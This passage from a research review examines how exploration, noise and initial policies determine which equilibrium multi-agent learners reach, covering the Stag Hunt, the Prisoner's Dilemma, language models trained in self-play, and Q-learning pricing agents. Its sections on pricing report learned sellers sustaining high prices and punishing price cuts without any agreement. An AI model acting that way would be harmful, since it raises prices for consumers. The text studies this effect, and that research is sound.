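where uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) is agent i's average payoff from action a. As T falls to zero, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, two agents with the same temperature must also have the same probability of Stag at any rest point, so the condition reduces to

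$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{4p-3}{T}.$$

### How a pair loses Stag for good

At low temperatures, this equation has three solutions. One is near mutual Stag and another is near mutual Hare. The third lies between them and, for agents that start with equal probabilities, separates the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other.

| Temperature | Stag solution | Dividing line | Hare solution |
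|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.78 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.992 | 0.83 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.972 | 0.87 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | none | none | below 0.0001 |
| 1 | none | none | 0.06 |
| 4 | none | none | 0.42 |

As the temperature T rises, the Stag solution falls and the dividing line rises until they meet at p = 0.92, when T is about 0.28. Above that temperature, neither exists. Exploration therefore shrinks the Stag basin well before eliminating it. For example, a pair that starts at p = q = 0.85 ends near mutual Stag when T is 0.1 but near mutual Hare when T is 0.25.

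The collapse is abrupt because each agent's exploration makes Stag less attractive to the other. Suppose the temperature T is 0.3. If an agent's partner always hunts Stag, the agent's softmax response is to hunt Stag 97 percent of the time. The response to a partner at 97 percent is 95 percent, followed by 93, 92 and 90 percent, and the sequence settles only when both agents almost always hunt Hare. At a temperature of 0.25, the same sequence stops at 97 percent.

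If the temperature for a pair at mutual Stag rises slowly from 0.1 to 0.25, both agents hunt Stag slightly less, and lowering the temperature again restores their old behaviour. If the temperature instead rises to 0.3 and stays there long enough, the pair moves to Hare. The Stag solution exists again once the temperature returns to 0.1, but the agents now hunt Stag less than once in 10,000 rounds, far below the dividing line of 0.78, so they remain at Hare. This is hysteresis, in which reversing a parameter change does not restore the earlier outcome. More exploration doesn't help either, because even at an extremely high temperature the agents hunt Stag only half the time, which is below the dividing line at every lower temperature.

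A single exploring agent can have the same effect. If its partner's temperature is zero, the pair leaves mutual Stag once the explorer's own temperature exceeds 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. Above that level, the explorer hunts Stag less than three quarters of the time even when its partner always does, so Hare becomes the partner's better choice.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, explain these jumps with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how a small change in a parameter can make a rest point disappear. They ran a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 3 for mutual Stag, 1.5 for mutual Hare, and 2 for hunting Hare beside a Stag hunter. The agents began near mutual Stag with little exploration, raised it to a peak halfway through the run, then reduced it to zero and finished at mutual Hare. Leonardos and Piliouras call the process path dependent because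 its outcome depends on the whole history of exploration, not just its final level.

Their analysis also identifies when the jump is permanent. In some two-action coordination games, such as the Stag Hunt, both agents prefer the same action against a partner who flips a coin. No rest point then lies between one half and the mixed equilibrium, so agents that explore enough and then stop always end at the risk-dominant equilibrium. If that equilibrium is also the better one, a burst of exploration moves agents out of the worse one. In other games exploration can hurt them, and Leonardos and Piliouras prove that it can raise or lower payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. In the Battle of the Sexes, where each agent prefers a different equilibrium, the outcome depends on when and how strongly each one explores. In one of their runs, the pair jumped to the other equilibrium and then returned.

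This matters for the common practice of starting training with heavy exploration and gradually reducing it. In the Stag Hunt, keeping the exploration rate above 0.28 for long enough erases any difference between initial policies. Every pair then ends at Hare, including those that would have cooperated without exploring.

### Enough exploration leaves one equilibrium in any game

The disappearance of all but one equilibrium is not special to the Stag Hunt. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that in any game with N agents, the Q-learning dynamics reach a unique quantal response equilibrium from every start if every agent's temperature satisfies

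$$T_i > \delta\,(N-1).$$

Here δ is the most that one agent can change another agent's payoff from a fixed action by switching its own action. The proof uses the idea behind Rosen's condition from the previous section. Above the threshold, the curvature that exploration adds outweighs the agents' influence on one another. The same bound rules out cycles and chaos.

The guarantee can require far more exploration than necessary. In the Stag Hunt, a partner's switch changes the payoff of Stag from 4 to 0, so δ = 4 and the guarantee applies only above a temperature of 4, although the actual threshold is 0.28. At a temperature of 4, each agent hunts Stag 42 percent of the time and earns about 2.44, less than it would earn at either mutual Stag or mutual Hare. Hussain and colleagues also saw payoffs fall in their experiments as exploration forced the agents to converge. They give a condition under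 which agents that never settle earn more on average than they would at the equilibrium.

Purely competitive games can require much less exploration. Leonardos and colleagues prove that in networks of two-player zero-sum games, any positive temperatures are enough to give a unique equilibrium, which the agents approach exponentially fast from any start that gives every action some probability. In Matching Pennies, players with a common temperature T no longer circle forever. Once they are close to the centre, their distance from it shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−Tt). The equilibrium is at equal odds for every temperature, so the players forget their start and lose nothing once they settle. However, all the agents may need to explore, because some of these networks still cycle if only a few do.

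All these results treat the temperature as set from outside. If agents adjust their own exploration, the starting point can matter again. In the model of *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), each of two agents shifts its exploration rate slightly after every game in whichever direction raises its payoff. For most parameter values, there are four pairs of rates at which neither agent gains from a small change, and the agents' initial rates help determine which pair they reach.

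### Rare errors and stochastic stability

Suppose agents choose the best reply except for occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, a population at mutual Stag or mutual Hare never leaves. With any positive error rate ε, the share of time it spends in each state approaches the same long-run distribution wherever it starts, as in the earlier two-agent example. An outcome is stochastically stable if its share in that distribution does not approach zero as ε approaches zero.

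Two papers in the same 1993 issue of *Econometrica* established the approach. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread and random mutations never stop. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modeled players who respond to incomplete information about past play and sometimes make mistakes. Young proved a general theorem for calculating which outcomes are stochastically stable. Coordination games typically have only one such outcome, and the population plays it almost all the time when mistakes are very rare.

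Suppose ten agents play the Stag Hunt, and in each period every agent chooses the best reply to the previous period's shares. Stag is the best reply if more than three quarters of the agents hunted it, which means at least eight of the ten. But each agent independently takes the wrong action with probability 0.05.

If all ten agents intend to hunt Stag, at least three must err in the same period to make Hare the best reply. The chance of this is 1.15 percent, so the population leaves Stag after about 87 periods on average. If all ten intend to hunt Hare, at least eight must err at once to make Stag the best reply. The chance of this is 1.6 in a billion, so the average wait is about 620 million periods. Hare is the stochastically stable outcome because leaving it takes more simultaneous errors than leaving Stag.

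| Error rate | Average wait to leave Stag | Average wait to leave Hare | Long-run share of time at Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87 periods | 620 million periods | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.01 | 8,800 periods | 230 trillion periods | 1 in 26 billion |
| 0.001 | 8.4 million periods | 2 × 10²² periods | 1 in 3 quadrillion |

The same comparison works for agents that dislike or seek risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) derives the long-run ratio between two equilibria from the difference in how hard they are to leave, which here takes three errors for one and eight for the other. Attitudes to risk change how hard each equilibrium is to leave by changing when each action looks better. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) reports that if attitudes differ within a population, there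 may also be a third, polarised equilibrium in which two groups permanently take different actions.

### How long forgetting takes

Stochastic stability describes a long-run distribution that is the same for every starting point, but it reliably predicts behavior only if the agents play long enough for errors to move them away from where they started. Over 1,000 periods with an error rate of 0.05, a population that began at Stag has almost certainly moved to Hare, as predicted. With an error rate of 0.001, the same population is still at Stag with a probability of 99.99 percent. A population that began at Hare is also still there, so predicting what these agents do after 1,000 periods requires knowing where they started.

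The table also shows that rarer errors make the long-run prediction sharper but lengthen the wait before it applies. Larger populations have a similar effect, because the number of simultaneous errors needed grows with the number of agents. With 50 agents and an error rate of 0.05, thirteen must err together to leave Stag, which takes about 1.3 million periods on average instead of 87. Noise therefore erases history in the limit, but often not within any period that a designer or user would care about. Other kinds of noise can erase it faster, especially if agents revise one at a time and a few errors in succession are enough.

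Ordinary Q-learners face a similar problem, caused by random fluctuations in their estimates instead of simultaneous mistakes. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) analyses a repeated dilemma with a constant exploration rate. The agents leave an equilibrium only if fluctuations change an agent's ranking of its actions in at least one state, most likely the one where its best two actions are closest in value. The paper compares permanent defection with win-stay, lose-shift, a cooperative strategy that repeats an action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. A heuristic calculation suggests that cooperation dominates in the long run if the discount factor exceeds a critical value. More exploration raises this value, and a larger reward for cooperating lowers it.

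### When satisfied agents make fewer errors

The prediction that Hare wins also relies on agents erring equally often at both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman questioned this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996). If errors represent experiments, agents stuck at a worse equilibrium have much more reason to experiment than agents that already earn the highest payoff in the game.

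Bergin and Lipman's example is a coordination game in which agents get 8 each at one equilibrium and 6 each at the other. With equal error rates, a large population spends almost all its time at the equilibrium worth 6, which is risk-dominant. If the error rate is instead ε near that equilibrium and εᵃ near the better one, any exponent a above 3/2 reverses the prediction for a large population. Halving the error rate at one equilibrium would not reverse it, because a constant factor stops mattering as ε approaches zero.

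They prove more generally that suitable small error rates, which differ between states, can produce approximately any long-run distribution that is possible without errors, including one that puts all its weight on a chosen equilibrium. Stochastic stability therefore gives a definite prediction only together with an account of why agents make errors and how often in each situation.

In the ten-agent example, if Hare hunters still err once in 20 actions, the population spends more time at Stag than at Hare when Stag hunters err less than about once in 4,200 actions. At that threshold, the population takes an average of 620 million periods to leave either equilibrium, so in practice the starting point decides the outcome.

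### Learning rules designed to select an equilibrium

In the Stag Hunt calculation described earlier, occasional errors keep a pair at mutual Hare. Garrido-Merchán concludes from this that independent learners with persistent exploration select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, even when another has a higher payoff, and that more data or larger networks will not change this. He bases this on that one example and one learning rule, log-linear learning, under which agents make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Other rules with persistent exploration select different equilibria.

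One such rule, which Zhang and colleagues use as a building block, gives each agent a mood. A content agent repeats its last action and very rarely experiments, while a discontent agent acts at random. When the joint outcome changes, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−r), where r is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the Stag Hunt payoffs by 4 gives r = 1 at mutual Stag and 0.75 at mutual Hare. If ε is 0.1, an agent is certain to be content with Stag but has only a 56 percent chance of being content with Hare. As ε falls to zero, the rule selects the outcome with the highest total payoff, provided that every group of agents is affected by the agents outside it. That outcome need not be an equilibrium, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is mutual cooperation.

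Zhang and colleagues extend rules like these from one-shot games to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. In their algorithm, a critic estimates the long-run value of every joint action in every state. In each state, an actor treats those values as the payoff table of a one-shot game and applies the chosen rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule's selection properties in one-shot games carry over to the policies selected in the long run. Log-linear learning selects the policies with the highest potential in Markov potential games, and the mood rule selects those with the highest total payoff.

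The guarantees apply only as the noise vanishes, so slow convergence remains a serious problem. Under the mood rule, a content agent experiments with probability εᶜ, where c must be at least the number of agents. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, a content agent experiments at most once in ten billion rounds on average.

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, make exploration depend on an agent's expected payoff. Each agent holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a softmax response to it for a long block of rounds. It then sometimes tests the belief against the actions it observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If it passes, the agent may still draw a new one, with probability ξᵘ, where u is its expected payoff and ξ is a small number. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, agents at mutual Stag explore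 with probability ξ⁴ and agents at mutual Hare with probability ξ³. For ξ = 0.1, agents explore after one in 10,000 passed tests at Stag and one in 1,000 at Hare. As ξ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time at Stag. Persistent exploration thus selects Stag if it depends on an agent's current payoff, but Hare if it depends on how much payoff a particular mistake would lose.

The agent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to disturb an equilibrium, so Yang and Wu's rule selects the approximate equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff. This equilibrium can differ from the one with the highest total payoff. For example, the rule selects an equilibrium that gives two agents 2 each over one that gives them 10 and 1.

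Agents can also tilt the selection in their own favour by changing how they explore. In Yang and Wu's version of the Battle of the Sexes, two players get 2 and 1 if they both choose opera, and 1 and 2 if they both choose football. With identical exploration rules, both outcomes are stochastically stable. If the second player instead explores as though its payoffs were 0.1 lower, only football is stochastically stable, because the second player now explores more under opera than the first player does under football.

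Learning may select outcomes that benefit the agents but harm everyone else. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the rule to Markov games without a fixed end, in which agents may see only noisy signals of one another's actions. The paper applies the rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can condition their choices on recent history. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more profit than the one-shot equilibrium. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. In the two-firm market of the previous section, the one-shot equilibrium has a price of 4 and a profit of 16 per firm. Sharing the monopoly output would raise the price to 6 and each firm's profit to 18, although the learning rule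 does not require the firms to maximise their joint profit.

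## What independent learners do in sequential social dilemmas

In a sequential social dilemma, an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as which to do. For example, it may need to learn to corner prey with a partner or to hit a moving rival. How hard these skills are to learn can affect the outcome as much as the payoffs do.

Most experiments in sequential social dilemmas change the environment or the agents' settings and compare the results, but a difference found this way does not establish path dependence. To test for path dependence, researchers keep the game and settings fixed and vary the initial policies or the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

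### Gathering and Wolfpack

Much of the later work builds on two grid games from 2017, in which Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learners, which estimate the values of actions with a neural network instead of a table. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits disappears for a set number of steps. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter until it returns. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close.

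After 40 million training steps, agents in Gathering fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or reached wolves farther from the prey.

The differences in aggression appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the rate of firing changed, it almost always rose. These differences were between environments, not between runs in the same environment, so they are not evidence of path dependence. Leibo and colleagues did not compare seeds, and all their agents started by acting entirely at random. The experiment shows that scarcity leads to more conflict among these learners, but it does not show whether two runs with equally scarce apples could end differently.

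They also changed the agents and kept the games fixed:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
| Larger memory of past steps | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

In both games, the larger network made the harder policy more common (last row). In Gathering, defecting is harder, because an agent must aim at a moving rival, while it can pick apples almost without regard to the other agent. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder, because a wolf must coordinate with its partner, while a lone wolf needs only to catch the prey. One could not have predicted this difference from the payoffs alone, since both games yield Prisoner's Dilemmas when reduced to the four payoffs R, P, S and T.

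### A Stag Hunt in which agents must learn to hunt

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) kept the payoffs fixed and varied only the environment. Two agents move on a 5-by-5 grid with one stag and two plants. If they reach the stag's cell together, each earns 25. An agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1, and an agent that reaches a plant earns 2. The agents' starting cells, the stag's starting cell and the stag's movement can each be random or not, which gives eight environments. When its movement is not random, the stag moves towards the nearest agent. In each environment, Yasir and colleagues trained independent agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, using five random seeds.

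In five worlds, the agents learned a mixture of hunting and foraging. In the other three, they foraged almost exclusively, and their combined reward rarely exceeded 4 out of a possible 50. Tuning the settings and training twelve times as long did not change this.

Yasir and colleagues attribute the result to complexity, by which they mean the amount of randomness in the world. However, more randomness does not always lead to less hunting. In one of the three foraging worlds, only the stag's movement is random, yet when its starting cell is random as well, the agents learn to hunt some of the time. The stag moves randomly in all three foraging worlds, so its random movement probably matters more than randomness in general.

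They also describe mutual foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but by Harsanyi and Selten's product test, mutual hunting is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. An agent that leaves mutual hunting loses 23, while one that leaves mutual foraging loses 3. Hunting is therefore the better choice when the partner hunts more than 11.5 percent of the time. If hunting and foraging were actions in a payoff table, following the plain gradient would lead to mutual foraging from only 2.7 percent of starting points.

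Much of the agents' difficulty seems to lie in discovering how to hunt, since two untrained agents will rarely step onto a wandering stag at the same moment. In a control experiment, Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their total reward, which removes any conflict or distrust between them. It performed about as badly in the same three worlds. The usual explanation for such failures is the penalty for hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that independent learners settle on the safe equilibrium when a lone hunter's payoff is low enough. In these worlds, however, a lone hunter loses little compared with what a pair can gain.

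A further experiment changed the agents' starting policies. For the first half of training, Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for foraging and charged a small penalty for every step, so that the agents learned to hunt. For the second half, they restored the original game. In all three worlds, the agents went on hunting often enough to earn far more than foragers do. Yasir and colleagues then paired agents from the two kinds of training:

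| Random features of the world | Hunter with hunter | Hunter with forager | Forager with either | Hunting pays if the chance of meeting a hunter exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11% |
| Stag's movement, agents' start | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14% |
| All three | 8.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 19% |

The first three columns of figures are average rewards per episode, and the last column follows from them. The game and the learning rule were the same in both cases, but different initial policies led to different outcomes, which is path dependence in the sense used here. However, the second phase was only half as long as the original runs, so hunting might still have declined later.

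The single policy that controlled both agents also varied widely between seeds in the easier worlds, and even in the world with no random features, some runs ended in very different strategies. Path dependence can thus arise with only one learner. Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, find the same in a mathematical model, where an agent facing a risky choice can have two stable strategies. Whether it has two depends on how heavily it weights good outcomes, how much it discounts the future and how finely it distinguishes rewards.

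Sometimes an agent's settings are enough to select the equilibrium. In a larger grid version of the Stag Hunt, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt stag together, while highly risk-averse agents both learned to hunt hare.

### Two outcomes at the same settings

Removing randomness from the learning process shows how much the outcome depends on the starting point alone. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues do this in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025) by replacing each random update with its average. Their example is a game with a prosperous state and a degraded one. In the prosperous state, two agents choose whether to contribute to a public good, and each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse in that round. After a collapse, both agents lose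 5 per round until the environment recovers, which takes 100 rounds on average.

They ran the model from 250 random starting policies for each value of the discount factor. Below 0.7, every run ended in full defection, and above 0.85, every run ended in full cooperation. Between these values, both outcomes were stable, and which one the agents reached depended on their starting policies. The cooperative basin grew across this range, so more runs ended in full cooperation and the average level of cooperation rose smoothly. A plot of the averages would therefore suggest that agents become gradually more cooperative, even though each run ended in either full cooperation or full defection.

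If the discount factor changes slowly while the agents are learning, their behavior shows hysteresis, meaning that it depends on the factor's earlier values as well as its current one. The agents switched from defection to cooperation when the discount factor rose to about 0.83, and kept cooperating until it fell back to about 0.7.

Near the basin boundary, it is also hard to tell when learning has finished. Two runs that started close to the boundary seemed to settle after about 180 steps, stayed almost still for more than 200 further steps, and then moved to opposite outcomes. Stopping them at step 300 would have given a result that neither run ended with.

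In this model patience leads to cooperation, while in Gathering it led to more defection. The findings are compatible because a higher discount factor favours behaviour whose benefits come later. In Gathering, an agent that shoots its rival loses time now but can then collect apples undisturbed. In the model, contributing to the public good prevents a later collapse.

The same settings can also produce different outcomes when the simulation includes randomness. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) simulates a population of reinforcement learners whose rewards depend partly on reputation. With identical parameters, one run ended in full defection and another at about 80 percent cooperation. In every case, cooperation fluctuated around 50 percent for roughly the first 10,000 steps, so its early level was of little use in predicting how a run would end.

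### How noise helps learners out of defection

Many papers since the 1990s have concluded that independent learners defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, show that whether such learners defect depends on the starting point, the settings and the length of the run. Their agents remember one round and, if they explore little, have three possible equilibria. One is permanent defection. Another is grim trigger, described earlier, in which agents cooperate only after mutual cooperation, so a single exploratory defection can end cooperation for a long time. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, in which agents also cooperate after mutual defection and so can recover from such a defection.

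Without noise in the learning process, at most 40 to 50 percent of random starts led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the agents learned from samples of actual play, the share rose above 80 percent. The share of runs at the other two equilibria first grew and then shrank, which means that random fluctuations in the estimates moved agents out of defection more easily than out of robust cooperation. This is the forgetting described in the previous section, and here it favours the better outcome. It takes around 100,000 steps if the agents update in batches and a million if they update after every step, so a short experiment would produce several outcomes and a long one mostly cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation in their influential 1996 study because the runs were too short and the agents explored too little.

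The result does not extend to every Prisoner's Dilemma. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defection leads to only one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a player who defects once earns 5 and then 1, instead of 3 and then 3. The total is the same, but the larger payoff comes sooner, so defecting is better at any discount factor below 1. Barfuss and Meylahn's main example has a weaker temptation. On a scale where mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, exploiting a cooperator gives 1.5, so a discount factor slightly above one half is enough to make cooperating better.

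Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse how the noise depends on the amount of data behind each update. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, and the rate at which agents move between equilibria falls exponentially as the batch grows. In simulations of a one-shot Stag Hunt that began at mutual defection, pairs with smaller batches reached cooperation sooner. In Gathering and Wolfpack, by contrast, a larger store of experience reduced defection, because the agents used the additional data to learn a skill, such as dodging the beam or coordinating a hunt. The agents in Geng and colleagues' games have no skill to learn, so more data only reduces the fluctuations that could move them out of mutual defection.

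Geng and colleagues also describe a game in which the learners' initial estimates affect the outcome even though there is only one equilibrium. Each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, and each round is a separate game, so defecting is always better for the individual player. Q-learners whose initial estimates are optimistic enough nevertheless cooperate more often than they defect, provided they explore with a probability below 1 − √(c/b). If the benefit is four times the cost, this threshold is one half. Geng and colleagues attribute the effect to biased estimates that the learners explore too little to correct.

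### How many seeds are enough

If a game has two outcomes at the same settings, a few runs can easily miss one of them. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of environments in which agents both cooperate and compete, reports an example. In a two-agent environment with unequal endowments, the average returns of four algorithms fell by between 59 and 93 percent when the test was extended from seven seeds to ten. The likely explanation is that runs end in either a high or a low cluster, and most of the first seven landed in the high one. A statistical test for two clusters supported this for two of the algorithms, MATD3 and MADDPG. For a third, M3DDPG, the results looked similar on a plot, but the test did not support two clusters, so the paper reports only high variance.

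If a quarter of all runs end in the worse outcome, five seeds will all miss it 24 percent of the time, and three seeds 42 percent of the time. Even when five out of five runs give the same result, up to 45 percent of runs could still end differently, at the 95 percent confidence level. Yasir and colleagues found foraging in every run of a world, so rarer outcomes remain possible, though their longer runs with tuned settings make frequent ones unlikely.

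### Language models drift to greedy play

The agents described so far started with random policies or random value estimates, whereas a large language model starts with habits learned from human text and from training to be helpful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these habits survive standard multi-agent reinforcement learning. They trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with each model playing against itself. The training method, a multi-agent version of GRPO, reinforces moves that led to above-average reward across several plays of the same game.

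They used three games of ten rounds each:

- **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the actions have the neutral names A and B so that the models are less likely to recognise the game.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls, which each of them values at 1 or 10. Both know all the values, and each proposes how much to keep. If the proposals exceed the supply, each agent gets a share in proportion to its proposal.
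- **Trust-and-Split.** The agents divide coins by the same rule, but each agent's value for the coins depends on a private rock-paper-scissors hand. They exchange one message each before proposing.

In the two splitting games, a pair does best if each item goes to the agent that values it more. Over many rounds both agents gain from this, but in any single round an agent earns more by claiming everything.

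All the models ended at or near the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all began above that level and drifted down. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level and then fell back, while Llama and Gemma began with low rewards and went straight to greedy play, so these results do not show training making initially cooperative models greedy. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for the maximum of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully told each other which hand they held but still claimed all the coins.

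### No path dependence, or one large basin?

In Piche and colleagues' experiments, models with different initial behaviour reached the same outcome, so there was no path dependence among the starting points tested. The starting point may not matter at all in these games, or greedy play may have a very large basin of attraction that contained all the models' starting points.

Whether a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has more than one equilibrium outcome can depend on whether the players know its length. If both know it will last ten rounds, defecting is always better in the last round, so cooperating in the ninth cannot earn a reward in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium outcome and there is nothing to select. If the length is random and the players are patient enough, cooperative equilibria also exist. Piche and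 colleagues report that it made no difference in practice whether games had a fixed or a random length.

Cooperation depends on how agents respond to defection, so a high initial rate of cooperation does not by itself put a pair inside a cooperative basin. Suppose an agent's partner always cooperates after the agent cooperates, and cooperates with probability 1 − r after the agent defects. With these payoffs, a single defection gains the agent 2 immediately and loses it 3r on average in the next round. At a discount factor of 0.9, which Piche and colleagues used for this game, defecting increases the agent's return unless r is at least 0.74. A generally cooperative model that forgives most defections therefore gives its partner an incentive to learn to defect, and in self-play that partner is the model itself. The training curves show average rewards, which cannot distinguish such a model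 from one that cooperates just as often but reliably punishes defection.

Some evidence favours the explanation that there is one large basin. Piche and colleagues used the standard method to train a new model against a frozen partner that punished greed and then forgave it, and the new model learned to cooperate. The partner had been trained with Advantage Alignment, a learning rule that takes the other agent's learning into account. Even with that rule, 2 of 8 seeds ended in greedy play. Standard training can therefore lead to cooperation in these games if the partner already reciprocates and does not change.

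The size of the greedy basin also varies across social dilemmas. At the opposite extreme, *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that when play can start again, the basin of the defecting strategy shrinks towards zero as strategies cover longer sequences of moves and players discount the future less.

To separate the two explanations for language models, an experiment could start both models from policies that reciprocate and then continue standard training, much as Yasir and colleagues did with agents that had already learned to hunt. If the models kept cooperating across many seeds, greedy play would be one of at least two stable outcomes. If they returned to greedy play, the starting point would matter little in these games, at least under this learning rule.

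## Outcomes that last because the alternatives are never tried: the case of pricing agents

An agent that has stopped exploring learns only about the actions it keeps taking. If it underestimates the payoff of another action, no later experience corrects the error. Two sellers whose pricing software works this way could keep prices high indefinitely without any agreement, even though either would earn more by undercutting the other.

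### Self-confirming equilibrium

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described this kind of stability in 1993 as a self-confirming equilibrium. Every player chooses a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. They may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Nash equilibrium is stricter because each strategy must be a best response to the others' actual strategies, including how they would react to a deviation.

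In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, two players might always cooperate, whatever the other does, while each believes that the other would answer a defection by defecting forever. Each expects 30 from continued cooperation and 14 from defecting (5 now and 1 in every later round), so both cooperate and see what they expected. But defecting in every round would earn 50, because the other player would keep cooperating. The players are in a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and a few trial defections would reveal the mistake.

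A Q-learner's table of estimates takes the place of explicit beliefs about its rival. Once exploration ends, the estimates for its usual actions stay accurate, and the others keep their values from training.

### Two sellers that learn to charge high prices

The best-known experiment on this question comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set prices simultaneously each period. The competitive price (the single-period Nash equilibrium) is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. The sellers choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each seller's state consists of both prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 estimates.

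In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. The sellers begin by choosing prices entirely at random, and their exploration rate decays exponentially, reaching 1 percent after about 1.15 million periods. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 sessions, the sellers' profits ended an average of 85 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

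In 28 percent of sessions, both sellers settled on the same constant price. In 37 percent they settled on two different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled. Calvano and colleagues attribute these differences to each pair's history. They also found that letting the sellers choose very low prices reduced profits, although the sellers never settled on those prices.

Calvano and colleagues investigated why neither seller undercut the other by forcing one to cut its price for a single period and then letting both learned policies run. The other seller cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the seller that made it in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts.

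They also pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. And sellers that had no memory or gave little weight to the future, so that punishment could not deter them, charged close to the competitive price. The interpretation matters legally because economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments.

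### Is the price drop a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then switched off learning and exploration and tested the frozen policies. On average, prices had settled 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. This index measures prices, so it is not directly comparable with the 85 percent for profits. The earlier result held up, with a forced one-period price cut losing money in 92 percent of pairs.

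They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 94 percent of pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, just as it did after an undercut, and both prices then returned to normal. If these price cuts served to deter undercutting, they would have no obvious use after a price rise.

The structure of the frozen policies explains why the two responses end the same way. Without randomness, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so every path must end at an attractor, which is either a fixed pair of prices or a cycle. In 89 percent of pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices would return to normal after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had already found this property in 92 percent of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the sellers systematically restart cooperation.

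Training does help prices return after a disturbance. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices returned after 70 percent of disturbances and took 14 periods, compared with 99 percent and 5 periods for trained pairs.

However, a single attractor does not rule out punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy from the previous section, leads back to mutual cooperation from every combination of past actions but can still make defection unprofitable. A more decisive test is whether any deviation is profitable.

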